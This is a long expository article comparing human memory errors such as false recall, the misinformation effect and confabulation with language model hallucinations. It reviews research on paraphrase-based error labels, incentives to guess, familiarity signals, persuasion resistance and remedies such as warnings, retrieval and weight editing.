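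Questions with numerical answers could separate the two. Nagy and colleagues describe earlier theories in which people combine an inexact stored value with what is typical. In its simplest form:

answer = w × stored value + (1 − w) × typical value

Suppose a bridge is 1,240 metres long, a typical bridge is 400 metres long, and w is 0.75. The answer is 0.75 × 1,240 + 0.25 × 400, or 1,030 metres. Answers of this kind would be too low for long bridges and too high for short ones, but they would still rise with the real length. If a model had stored nothing about individual bridges, it would answer about 400 metres for every one. A model that had kept only a rounded figure would answer 1,200 metres for this bridge, and its errors would not be biased towards the average.

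A fourth possibility is that a language model gives the exact length of some bridges and a typical length for others, with few answers in between, because it chooses one token after another. The small networks that stored facts as sums likewise answered with single attributes rather than blends.

### Models that retell stories

Several researchers have copied Bartlett's serial reproduction with language models, each of which rewrites the text it receives from the one before. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that a story retold 50 times in a chain went through phases with no changes and phases with many. The versions from the 14th retelling to the 41st stayed close in meaning. This may be a sign of an attractor, a kind of text that a chain moves towards and then stays at. The result is preliminary and comes from one chain.

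Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tracked how the texts changed in toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. They found attractors for these properties, which were stronger for toxicity than for length. The effects depended on the first text, the instructions, the model and its size.

The instructions need careful wording. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) argues that telling models to pass on a text "as accurately as possible" may help its meaning survive. Its telephone game with GPT-3.5 therefore included chains in which the instructions only asked the models to relay the message. The situation matters for people too. Bartlett noticed that people tend to become more concerned with accuracy when they enter an experiment, and in a later serial-reproduction experiment, people recalled stories better for a strict audience than for a lenient one.

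Like Bartlett's students, the models gradually turn a text into the kind they produce easily. But the students wrote from memory, while each model had the previous version in its context window, so we can learn from the changes how a model tends to write, but little about what it forgets. A closer copy of Bartlett's method would remove the text before the model retells it. In a hybrid model, that could mean keeping only the recurrent state, although the model might then not produce a coherent story.

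### How gist-like the models' memory is

On the first of the four tests, the recurrent state produces the human error. When they have only this state to rely on, some models accept related words they did not read nearly as often as the words they did. The complete models do not make this error because the cache prevents it. For facts stored in the weights, the evidence is indirect.

Knowledge of the material helps both people and models store it, as the experiments with shuffled chess positions and shuffled passages show. Delay is the most characteristic condition of human gist memory, but the hybrid experiments did not vary it. Researchers could do so by adding increasing amounts of unrelated text after the list and then removing the cache. If the model stopped recognising the list words before it stopped accepting *sleep*, its recurrent state would lose the details before the gist, as human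 memory does.

This comparison is strongest in its mechanism. Here researchers removed one store and the error appeared, whereas in the other experiments they mostly had to infer a model's memory process from its answers. The two stores also have roles close to those of the gist and verbatim traces. This applies only to hybrid models, because a standard transformer has no separate recurrent state for its text, and nobody has found two such stores in the weights.

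More exact information corrects gist-based errors in both people and models. A program can put the original text into a model's context window, much as a person can look something up in a diary. Repeating a detail strengthens exact memory both in people and in a model's weights, but engineers would have to know before training which details someone will ask about.

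## Wrong answers with no memory behind them

A person who remembers the gist of a story and invents details to fit still has a partial memory of it. Some false statements are made without even a partial memory. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, it may never have stored a date that it could distort. Such statements are often called confabulations, but psychiatrists, philosophers and language model researchers use that word in different ways.

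### Confabulation and misremembering

In psychiatry, confabulation is a symptom in which patients with brain damage, many of them with severe amnesia, say untrue things about their own lives without meaning to deceive anyone. A man who has been in hospital for weeks may say that he spent yesterday at the office. Many confabulations contain real memories from the wrong time, though the traditional explanation is that patients are filling gaps in their memory. The neurologist Armin Schnider described a woman in hospital who insisted on going home to feed her baby, although her child was over thirty years old.

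The philosopher Sarah Robins uses "confabulation" more narrowly, for errors in which nothing retained from the event explains what the person says. In a 2016 paper, she argued that the DRM error is misremembering, a separate kind of error. People accept *sleep* far more often after studying *bed*, *snore* and *doze* than after studying other words, so the error depends on what they have kept from the list. Someone who had forgotten the whole list would have no reason to prefer *sleep* to *library*. The two main explanations that Puddifoot and Bortolotti describe, activated associations and a retained gist, both start from the studied words.

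Puddifoot and Bortolotti also discuss imagination inflation, in which people who imagine an event that never happened become more confident that it did. In their example, Jei only imagined being left in a shopping mall as a child but believes it happened. By Robins's criterion, she confabulates, because she has retained her act of imagining but nothing from an actual event.

Kourken Michaelian rejects this criterion in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*. In his simulation theory, a person remembers an event by imagining it with a system that usually gets the past right, and the result need not contain any information kept from the event. A person with a false memory therefore misremembers if the system that produced it is reliable, and confabulates if it is unreliable. On this view, Jei misremembers, assuming that her memory generally works well.

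Michaelian's criterion is hard to apply to a language model. The same network gets most questions about famous people right and most about obscure birthdays wrong, so whether it counts as reliable depends on which questions we include. Robins's criterion depends on whether the model retained anything about this particular birthday, which experiments can at least partly determine.

### Asking the same question in other words

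*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, by Hazel Kim and colleagues, uses rewording to test whether a model can reach a fact. The paper reserves "hallucination" for wrong answers given without any sign of doubt. It calls such an error a semantic illusion if some rewording of the question gets the correct answer, and a confabulation if none does.

The first term comes from the Moses illusion, which Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson reported in 1981. The usual explanation is that people only roughly compare a question with what they know. Moses is similar enough to Noah to go unnoticed, since both are Old Testament figures with famous stories about water. If the question names Nixon instead, people notice the error at once.

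The term does not fit very well. In the Moses illusion, the question contains the mistake, and "two" would be the right answer if the question had named Noah instead of Moses. Kim and colleagues used questions with no deliberate mistake. A model that fails with one wording and succeeds with another is more like someone who cannot think of a name until a friend rephrases the question, which Schacter would call blocking.

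To label a question, the researchers compare a model's original answer with its answers under other conditions:

- No hallucination: the original answer is correct.
- Semantic illusion: the original answer is wrong, but the model answers correctly under at least one other condition.
- Expressed uncertainty: the model never answers correctly, but it admits doubt at least once.
- Confabulation: every answer is wrong and none expresses doubt.

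The conditions combined up to 30 paraphrases with several instructions and five settings for how the program chooses each token. Three of the instructions asked for a short answer. A second version of the test added a fourth, which told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

About ten paraphrases were enough for stable labels. The resulting labels agreed with those from all 30 paraphrases at a kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers therefore recommend ten paraphrases, with little or no randomness in the choice of tokens. They also checked whether the paraphrases gave the answer away, and found that on average a paraphrase made the correct answer no more probable than the original question did.

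The researchers tested Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Gemma 3 (12 billion) on factual questions that the models had to answer from their weights. The table shows how the wrong answers divided with ten paraphrases.

| Label | Short-answer instructions only | With the "I don't know" instruction added |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

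Nearly all the confabulations disappeared once the models were allowed to answer "I don't know". A single such answer among many wrong ones is enough to change the label, so the models may not have given it consistently.

### Detecting and correcting the two kinds of error

Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They gave the methods only the original questions, without the paraphrases or labels.

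Methods that detect errors by estimating a model's uncertainty missed 34% of confabulations and 36% of semantic illusions when the labels came from the short-answer instructions. With the fourth instruction, the only confabulations left were those where the model had the chance to express doubt but never did. The methods missed 50% of these, compared with 36% of semantic illusions. These rates are averages, and the methods differed widely. Those that used the model's internal states detected confabulations better than those that relied on expressions of doubt in its answers, since a confabulation contains none.

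The two kinds of error differed much more in how often they were corrected. Uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 2 to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations. That is still low if missing information causes the errors, and the researchers suspect that the added text often lacked the fact the model needed.

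The gap also appeared with methods that use no paraphrases, so the labels predict something beyond the test that produced them. If it had appeared only with methods based on rewording, it could have followed from the definitions, since an error that survives every rewording will naturally resist such methods.

### From "never recovered" to "not stored"

A model that never gives the right answer may still have stored the fact. Kim and colleagues treat their confabulation rate as an upper limit on how much knowledge a model cannot reach, because testing more rewordings can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion but not the reverse.

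Their conditions also left out intermediate reasoning, one of the most effective ways of recovering a fact, because the instructions required short answers. Such reasoning had helped the models that Calderon and colleagues tested to recall facts they had encoded. One could also apply Calderon's test for encoding to the questions labelled as confabulations.

Another test could adapt a finding by Hermann Ebbinghaus, who reported in 1885 that lists he could no longer recall took him less time to relearn than they had taken to learn. Researchers could train a model on real facts it had never produced and on invented facts of the same kind, then compare how many repetitions each set needed. If the model learned the real facts faster, it had probably retained something about them.

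The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model can be right by luck. Suppose a question has ten plausible answers and the model picks one at random each time. The chance of at least one correct answer in ten further attempts is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

The question would then probably count as a semantic illusion, although the model had stored nothing about the answer. For half of the semantic illusions, Gemma answered at most 17% of the paraphrases correctly, and Llama at most 13%. These rates are far above chance if the answer is a person's name, but not if it is one of a few continents or decades. The check for hints does not rule out luck. It would help to know whether the correct answer appeared more often than each wrong one.

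The label "confabulation" also covers errors that come from memory. A model that has learned from false training text that Berlin is the capital of France might answer "Berlin" however the question is worded. A model in which a common fact has displaced a rarer one might also repeat the same wrong answer. The rule treats these stable answers the same as guesses that change each time, because it depends only on whether an answer is correct and whether it expresses doubt.

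### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues explain why a model that has not stored a fact often answers anyway instead of declining. They give separate arguments for the first stage of training and for the later stages.

The first argument compares writing true statements with recognising them:

1. Take a set of statements about birthdays, half of them true and half with random wrong dates, and try to sort them.
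2. A language model can do the sorting. A statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold.
3. If the model has no information about a birthday, it cannot sort those statements well. It must then be giving true statements too little probability or false ones too much.
4. A model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text will therefore sometimes write false dates.

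In symbols:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

V is the number of acceptable answers to a question and E is the number of wrong ones. For a birthday, the right date and "I don't know" are acceptable and the other 364 dates are wrong, so V/E is about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and the first stage of training tends to make it small. If the model sorts 40% of the statements wrongly, its error rate when answering must be at least 79% minus δ.

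The argument does not involve memory. It also explains why the share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text matters so much. Alan Turing showed that the share of observations that have occurred only once can be used to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. Here, a new observation is a birthday missing from the training text, so the model has nothing to misremember.

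Such errors are avoidable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never make them.

Later training could teach a model to decline to answer, but accuracy scores discourage this. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first guesses on the remaining 40, and the second declines to answer them. The table gives their expected results.

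| Model | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy score | Score with 3 points off for each error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | −44 |
| Admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

A model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer scores higher on accuracy than one that says "I don't know", even if both know the same facts. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit.

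They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each error. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. With a 90% chance, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer.

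This explains why a model might acquire a habit of guessing, but it does not show that any particular error is a guess. DeepSeek-V3 gave its three dates despite an instruction to answer only if it knew, which is some evidence of such a habit.

### Free and forced report

People also make more errors when they have to answer every question. In experiments published in 1996, Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith first made participants answer general knowledge questions, guessing if necessary, and say how confident they were in each answer. The participants then went through the questions again, but could withhold answers. They earned money for correct answers and lost it for wrong ones. The answers they gave this time were considerably more accurate than their forced answers, though they also withheld some correct ones. They withheld more when errors cost more.

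Koriat and Goldsmith distinguished monitoring, which is judging how likely an answer is to be right, from control, which is deciding whether to give it. Freedom to withhold answers improves accuracy only if monitoring works. Their second experiment included questions that people tend to answer wrongly with high confidence, and the option to withhold helped much less on those.

Accuracy tests keep language models under forced report. The "I don't know" instruction that Kim and colleagues added was a mild form of free report, without a penalty for errors. The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose is closer to Koriat and Goldsmith's payments. It gives a model a reason to withhold doubtful answers, but the model still needs a way to tell which answers are doubtful. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI result in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched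 its accuracy after the first stage of training, but less closely after reinforcement learning. Later training may therefore have made these probabilities, one source of information for monitoring, less reliable.

### Familiar names and missing facts

People sometimes judge whether they know something by how familiar it seems. In the false-fame experiment, which Larry Jacoby and colleagues published in 1989, participants read a list of names such as Sebastian Weisdorf and were told that none were famous. When tested immediately, they could use this information to reject the names. A day later, they were more likely to call these names famous than non-famous names they had not read. The names from the list still seemed familiar, but the participants no longer remembered why.

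Language models also have internal signals that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity down into many separate signals, and found some that were active almost only after known names and others almost only after unknown ones. A signal for unknown names responded to the non-existent film "20 Angry Men" and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

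The researchers next changed the strength of these signals in the chat versions of the models, which sometimes decline to answer. Strengthening the unknown-name signal made the version with 2 billion weights decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-name signal reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one case it made the model invent an answer about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in larger models.

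When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name signal, the parts of the network that retrieve facts about a name also attended less to that name, even if it was a known one. If the signal were active by mistake, it could therefore stop a model from retrieving a fact it had stored. They found both signals in versions of the models without chat training, so that training seems to have connected existing signals to refusal.

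Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, seems to decline to answer questions by default. Signals that favour refusal are active whenever a user asks a question, and signals for known names suppress them. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it has no record of him. When researchers strengthened the known-name signals, the model named a seemingly random sport instead.

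The same arrangement can produce errors about people the model does recognise. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. The known-name signals were active, though more weakly than for the basketball player Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these signals strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

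In both the false-fame experiment and this example, a familiar name leads to an answer that knowledge doesn't support. But Jacoby's participants were wrong about why the name was familiar, whereas the model correctly recognized Karpathy as well known and lacked, or could not retrieve, the title of one of his papers. A closer copy of the experiment would train a model on pages that repeatedly mention invented people and state that they are not famous. If the model later declined fewer questions about these people than about names absent from its training data, exposure alone would have made it more likely to answer.

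A model with an internal signal for unknown names may still answer questions about them. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested Bielik, a family of Polish language models, with questions about athletes. Some of the athletes did not exist, and others were real but unfamiliar to the models. The researchers could tell almost perfectly from the models' internal activity whether a name was unfamiliar, even in the version with 1.5 billion weights. Yet in 2,520 answers, the models refused only twice and expressed doubt once. The paper attributes this to how the models were tuned. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, Bielik has information it could use for monitoring but lacks the control to act on it.

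*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measured how well models recognise people's names. It found that some models often said they did not know an obscure person, while others always produced a confident biography.

Whether a model recognises a name is also a poor guide to whether it knows a particular fact about the person. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for signals of uncertainty just before an answer. Given one random wrong answer and one random right answer, the best signal they found in an earlier Gemma model could identify the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

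### Which wrong answers are memory errors

A wrong answer is a memory error if the model retained something relevant and then distorted it or failed to retrieve it. The table applies this definition to several kinds of mistakes.

| Wrong answer | Likely cause | Memory error? |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting Kaplan with another author's paper on scaling laws | A better-known fact displaced a rarer one | Yes |
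| A wrong answer that becomes right when someone rewords the question | The model stored the fact but did not reach it | Yes, unless the right answer was luck |
| A popular misconception | The model learned a false statement accurately | No |
| Three different dates for one birthday | The model guessed | Not if it never stored the date |
| The wrong number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" | The model processed the word badly | No |

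A language model that repeats a popular misconception has accurately reproduced an error in its training text. Similarly, a person who repeats a myth from a schoolbook correctly remembers what the book said.

Miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" does not depend on stored facts about the world, because the word is in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, although the word has only one D. Models receive the word in pieces such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

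Even a pure guess uses some stored knowledge, since a model must know what a birthday is to reply with a date. By Robins's criterion, this is not enough to make the answer a misremembering, because the knowledge is not about Kalai. But a model could also retain part of a fact, such as the season of a birthday. One could test this by asking for Kalai's birthday a hundred times and comparing the answers with those for invented people. If the dates for Kalai fell more often in autumn, when he was born, the model had probably kept something about his birthday, and its wrong answers would be partly misremembered. The three dates DeepSeek-V3 gave were in January, June and July.

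## Whether remedies for human memory errors work on models

A remedy for a memory error can work only if the correct information still exists, in memory or outside it. A reminder would not help a model give a birthday it never stored, but a witness who saw a hammer and later heard about a screwdriver may still remember the hammer. Psychologists have tried several ways of helping such witnesses, and some have close counterparts for language models.

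### Warnings

Warnings are meant to improve monitoring: someone who knows that a DRM list has a missing word can check more carefully whether *sleep* was on it. Coane, McBride and colleagues (2021) report in *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm* that a warning before the list reduces the error but does not eliminate it. Making each word more distinctive also helps only partly.

With witnesses, a warning usually has to come after the misinformation, because the police rarely know in advance what a witness will hear. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, combined 25 papers in which researchers warned people just before the memory test. They measured the effect of misinformation with an odds ratio:

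odds ratio = odds of a correct answer without misinformation / odds of a correct answer with it

If 80% of people answer correctly without misinformation, their odds are 80/20, or 4. If 60% of misled people answer correctly, their odds are 60/40, or 1.5, and the odds ratio is 4/1.5, or 2.67. A ratio of 1 means that the misinformation had no effect.

In direct comparisons, warnings lowered the ratio from 3.40 to 1.47 for memory of the original details, and from 4.84 to 2.10 for accepting the false ones. Blank and Launay divide the ratio with a warning by the ratio without one, and report that both effects fell to 43% of their original size. But a ratio of 1 means no effect, so this division doesn't show how much of the effect remained. On a logarithmic scale, where no effect is zero, 31% of the first effect and 47% of the second remained.

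The warnings raised the scores of misled people and lowered everyone else's almost not at all. They therefore improved accuracy, unlike the warning about recombined nonsense words, which only made students more cautious. They came too late to change what people had stored, so many of the misled people must still have had the original detail in memory. But the misinformation had probably damaged some memories. Blank and Launay cite an earlier meta-analysis of McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test, which found that misinformation had a small but reliable effect even when the suggested answer was not an option.

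Blank and Launay found no reliable difference in effect between naming the false detail and warning people only that a report might contain errors. Warnings worked better when researchers also explained why they had planted the misinformation, but only three of the papers tested this. The timing of a warning may matter more than its level of detail. In a later experiment, people who had already taken one memory test benefited from a warning given soon after the misinformation, but not from one given a day later.

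*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies from 1975 to 2025, confirms that warning people after they encounter misinformation reduces its effect. Warnings that help witnesses do not work against every kind of false information, however. When Marsh and Fazio warned readers about errors in fiction, the warnings did not change what the readers repeated.

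### Warnings and training for models

Xu and colleagues tested two similar defences on models in MANBENCH, where other agents argue for a wrong answer. Their "cognitive anchoring" prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge, examine the group's claims sceptically and justify any change of mind. Their "source scrutiny" prompt told it to look for attempts at persuasion and distrust agreement that seemed too neat. The table shows how many of GPT-4o's initially correct answers became wrong.

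| What the model read | No defence | Cognitive anchoring | Source scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion without roles | 46.0% | 17.8% | 26.5% |
| Discussion with roles | 56.0% | 17.0% | 25.2% |
| Summary of a discussion with roles | 33.6% | 15.2% | 14.5% |

The model's results can be roughly compared with people's. GPT-4o answered 74% of the questions correctly alone and 44% after a discussion without roles, an odds ratio of 3.62. With anchoring, it lost far fewer correct answers. If it also corrected as many of its initial mistakes as it did without anchoring, it would have answered about 65% correctly, for a ratio of 1.54. The human ratios for original details were 3.40 without a warning and 1.47 with one. The match is this close partly by luck, since the ratios depend on how persuasive the researchers made the misinformation, but anchoring clearly helped the model about as much as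 warnings help people.

Anchoring is stronger than most warnings because it tells the model to base its conclusion on its own knowledge alone. The nearest human equivalent is telling people that none of the correct answers appeared in the misleading story. Such an instruction is safe only when it is true. The other agents in this test were always wrong, but in ordinary use a model that follows the same prompt may dismiss someone who is correcting it.

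A second defence, in which Xu and colleagues trained models on examples of successful resistance, shows the drawback. Before this training, Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, abandoned 99.5% of its correct answers when faced with groups whose members had roles, and afterwards it abandoned 18.2%. But when the other agents argued for the correct answer, the trained model abandoned its own correct answer in 38.5% of cases. If it had ignored the group, it would have kept those answers, so it seems to have learned to contradict the group.

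The researchers then added training examples in which the group gave good advice. The model trained on this mix lost 21.5% of its correct answers when the group was misleading and only 1.1% when it was accurate. It accepted slightly more false claims than the earlier version, but it almost stopped losing correct answers by rejecting true ones. A developer who tested only on misleading discussions would have chosen the earlier, worse version.

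A warning against the DRM error would be most interesting to test in the hybrid models when they have only their recurrent state. In that condition, Qwen3.5-9B accepted related words that were not on the list almost as often as words that were, so a warning would probably make it reject more of both. A warning can improve accuracy only if the model has better information than it has been using.

### Questions about source

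Asking people where a memory came from changes what they look for in memory. Someone asked "Did you see a hammer?" may answer yes because a hammer seems familiar. Asking "Did you see it, read about it, or both?" makes them consider where that familiarity came from. In a 1989 experiment, Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson found that people who had read misleading text made far fewer errors about suggested items when they chose between sources than when they answered yes or no, and that the source question removed the misinformation effect.

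That result has two weaknesses. The participants read the misleading text immediately after the original material, when the two were probably easier to tell apart than they would be months later. The source test had four options, while the other test had just "yes" and "no", so part of the improvement could come from the format. Blank and Launay point out that in other experiments, people who took source tests often still claimed to have witnessed a suggested detail.

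Asking for a source can also produce a false one. Coane and colleagues describe experiments in which people confidently named a source for critical lures, although nobody had presented those words.

This danger is greater for language models, at least for facts stored in the weights. Models can answer correctly and still cite the wrong paper or an invented one. When a witness cannot say where she learned something, her hesitation gives the listener a reason to doubt her. A model that replies with an author, title and year removes that reason and may make a false claim more convincing. Special training can teach a model to name its sources, but asking for a source does not help the model link a fact to its source if it never learned that link in training.

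Asking a model where a claim came from is more promising when the source is in the context window. The answer may still be wrong, since most of the open models in the word-pair experiment could hardly tell their own words from the user's when asked directly. But a program can check the answer. It can ask the model to choose between the user's message, a particular document and "none of these", have it copy the relevant passage, and then search the transcript for that passage. A person has to rely on memory for this check. The search confirms where a claim appeared, but not whether the claim is true.

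The source-scrutiny prompt in MANBENCH tells the model to consider whether the other agents are trustworthy, which is slightly different from asking where a remembered item came from. It helped GPT-4o less than the anchoring prompt did when the model had the full discussion. The model did about equally well with either prompt when given only a summary, which contained less of the agents' behaviour to examine.

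### The cognitive interview

The psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed the cognitive interview in the 1980s to help witnesses retrieve more of what they had stored. The interviewer asks a witness to picture the scene again, recall how they felt, and report everything that comes to mind, however trivial. The witness may also recount the events in a different order or from another position. The method relies on the idea that a memory is easier to retrieve when the cues match those present at the event.

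In a 1999 meta-analysis by Günter Köhnken and colleagues, the method increased the number of correct details by 0.87 standard deviations and the number of incorrect ones by 0.28, compared with an ordinary interview. About 85% of the details were correct, compared with 82% in ordinary interviews. The police therefore get a fuller account, but its details are not much more reliable.

Matching cues can also reduce the influence of misinformation. In another experiment, 48 people read a description of a photograph and then saw the photograph. For half of them, the description contained errors. These errors affected later recognition when the test named objects in words, but not when it showed pictures of them. The pictures apparently gave people better access to what they had seen.

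The nearest equivalent for a model is to let it write down related information before answering. This intermediate reasoning helped Calderon and colleagues' models much more with facts they had encoded than with facts they had not, so the benefit came mostly from better retrieval, as it does in people. The models produced the extra cues themselves, much as a witness does by picturing a room.

Restoring the original context can have a large effect on models too. One of Huang and colleagues' models named a text's title far more often when given the whole text than when given only part of it. But a user who has the whole document seldom needs the model to remember it, whereas an interviewer who doesn't know what happened can still reinstate a witness's context by asking the witness to describe it.

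The instruction to report everything is riskier for a model than for a witness. A witness can report a fragment and say it is incomplete, but a model trained to give complete answers may add details it never stored. Researchers who test this instruction on models should count correct and incorrect details separately, as they do with witnesses, because otherwise a longer answer could look like better memory when the model had only guessed more.

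### Written records and retrieval

People use diaries and shopping lists to avoid relying on memory, but they can then remember less when the record is missing. Schacter, in *Memory Sins in Applied Settings*, describes an experiment in Kyoto in which people who had followed a route with Google Maps retraced it worse without the app than with it. People who had used a paper map did about equally well with or without help. In a second experiment, satellite navigation harmed people's memory for a route when they could otherwise give the route their full attention, but not when they were already distracted. Schacter finds no evidence so far that such tools weaken memory in general.

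Reading a document does not change a model's weights, so it neither harms the model's memory in a comparable way nor brings any lasting gain. Schacter also reviews classroom experiments in which students who took quizzes did better on exams one or two months later than students who reread the material. Answering the same question repeatedly does not strengthen a model's parametric memory.

The usual record for a model is an external store. Outside information did not correct most of the confabulations in Kim and colleagues' tests. Errors that remain after a program consults a store may come from the store itself, the search for the right passage, or the model's use of that passage.

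Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, traced errors through four memory systems tested on long conversations. The systems made 1,514 errors, and the researchers checked a sample by hand until they had 160 caused by the systems rather than by faulty test questions or grading. For each, they looked for the earliest faulty step that, if corrected, would have led to the right answer, provided that every later step then worked. For example, if a system correctly stored a user's preference and later overwrote it, the fault is in the update, even if it appears in an answer only months later.

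The systems failed in different places:

- Writing the record: Mem0, a system that extracts short notes from conversations, tended to keep general information about a user and drop the details.
- Updating the record: Mem0 sometimes changed the date of a note while leaving its content alone.
- Finding the record: three of the systems often failed to retrieve all the relevant notes, partly because the researchers passed on only the ten highest-ranked ones. The fourth kept its memory in the context window and retrieved nothing.
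- Using the record: all four systems sometimes gave a wrong answer although they had the related information. EverMemOS, which made few mistakes in writing notes, had trouble counting and combining them.

The first two faults look like human memory errors. Mem0 keeps the gist and loses the details, or separates an event from its time. But the loss happens when a program writes the note, so even a perfect search of the notes cannot recover the missing information. People's notes have the same weakness. A diary entry that reads "dinner with Anna" will not help someone who needs to know the time. The remedy is to keep the original conversation and consult it when the note is too general.

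Forgetting is a poor comparison for errors that remain after successful retrieval. A model that has the right notes but miscounts them has not lost any information. It needs a better way of working with the text, and adding more notes could make its task harder.

Finding the faulty step is difficult. An automatic method using GPT-5.4 identified the type of error in 54% of the 160 cases and the exact step in 38%. A simpler version that searched through the records found the exact step in 46%. The diagnoses were still useful. When Deng and colleagues used them to rewrite Mem0's prompts, its score on one set of conversations rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. Rewriting the prompts without the diagnoses lowered the score to 44.7%.

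### Remedies that people cannot use

A program can return a model to exactly the same state and sample a new answer as often as needed. An interviewer cannot do this with a witness, who remembers the first question and whose later report can be altered by it, as Loftus and Palmer showed. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues sampled models' answers repeatedly, grouped them by meaning and measured how widely they varied. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, their measure gave a wrong answer a higher score than a right one about 79% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The method works well for unstable guesses such as the three birthdays, but it cannot detect a falsehood that a model repeats every time, such as one it learned in training.

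People also can't delete a false passage from memory and can only hear a correction. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis with 6,878 participants, found that misinformation still had a large influence after correction (0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations). The influence was stronger when people had thought of their own reasons to believe the claim. Deleting the passage from a model's context should remove its influence completely. In MANBENCH, deleting a discussion with roles should bring Qwen3-235B's error rate from 74.8% back to about 25.5%, its rate when it answered alone.

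Getting this benefit requires knowing which text is false and removing everything derived from it. A summary, a saved note or the model's own explanation can carry the false claim into a new conversation. A model may be especially swayed by reasons it wrote itself, as people are, though that would need testing. Memory systems currently seldom delete anything. In Mem0, deletions made up about 1% of all changes to the store, and Deng and colleagues note that current tests rarely check deletions.

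If the false fact is in the weights, engineers can edit it by locating and changing the weights that strongly affect it, without retraining the whole model. Kevin Meng and colleagues reported in 2022 that their method made a new answer more probable than the old one in nearly all test cases in GPT-2 XL, and in about 96% when they reworded the prompt. They inserted false facts to measure the effect, but the same procedure could replace a false fact with a true one.

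An edited model may still fail to draw conclusions from the new fact. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that edited models could state the new facts but did very badly on questions that needed several steps of reasoning from them. Those models were small by current standards, but Slocum and colleagues more recently found that direct edits rarely produced beliefs as deep as those from training on varied documents. Retraining also has problems, as Tian and Rizoiu found with their corrected models in the card game. Research on the continued influence effect in people had already suggested checking whether a corrected fact is used, although the causes differ between people and models.

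Finally, researchers can read a model's internal signals while it answers. As with Bielik, these signals can show that a name is unfamiliar even when the answer expresses no doubt. A program could use such a signal to start a search or withhold the answer. The signals that Ferrando and colleagues found for particular facts were less reliable. These signals also can't supply a missing fact.

### Human predictions and machine results

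The last column of the table indicates whether research on people would have led one to expect the result in models.

| Error | Human remedy | Machine intervention | Evidence | Did the human case predict the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a suggested falsehood | Warning before the test | Anchoring prompt | Odds ratio from 3.40 to 1.47 in people; GPT-4o's lost answers from 46.0% to 17.8% | Yes, a large but incomplete reduction |
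| Adopting a suggested falsehood | Warning before the test | Training to resist groups | Llama's lost answers from 99.5% to 18.2%, but 38.5% lost to accurate groups | Only the benefit; warnings cost people little |
| Not knowing a fact's source | Choice between sources | Request for a citation | Fewer errors in people; GPT-4.1 named none of the papers behind the questions | No |
| Failing to retrieve a stored fact | Cognitive interview | Reasoning before the answer | 0.87 standard deviations more correct details in people; 40 to 65% of encoded facts recovered in models | Yes, though only roughly |
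| Missing or forgotten details | Written notes | External store and retrieval | Mem0 reached 66.7% after Deng and colleagues improved its prompts | Partly; notes omit details in both cases, but models also misuse complete notes |
| Unstable guess | No close equivalent | Repeated sampling | Right and wrong answers separated about 79% of the time | No |
| False claim in the context window | Correction | Deletion | The claim keeps influencing people; a model without the text should return to its original error rate | No |
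| False fact in the weights | Correction | Weight editing | New answer preferred in nearly all direct tests, but poor reasoning from it | Partly; people also fail to apply corrections |
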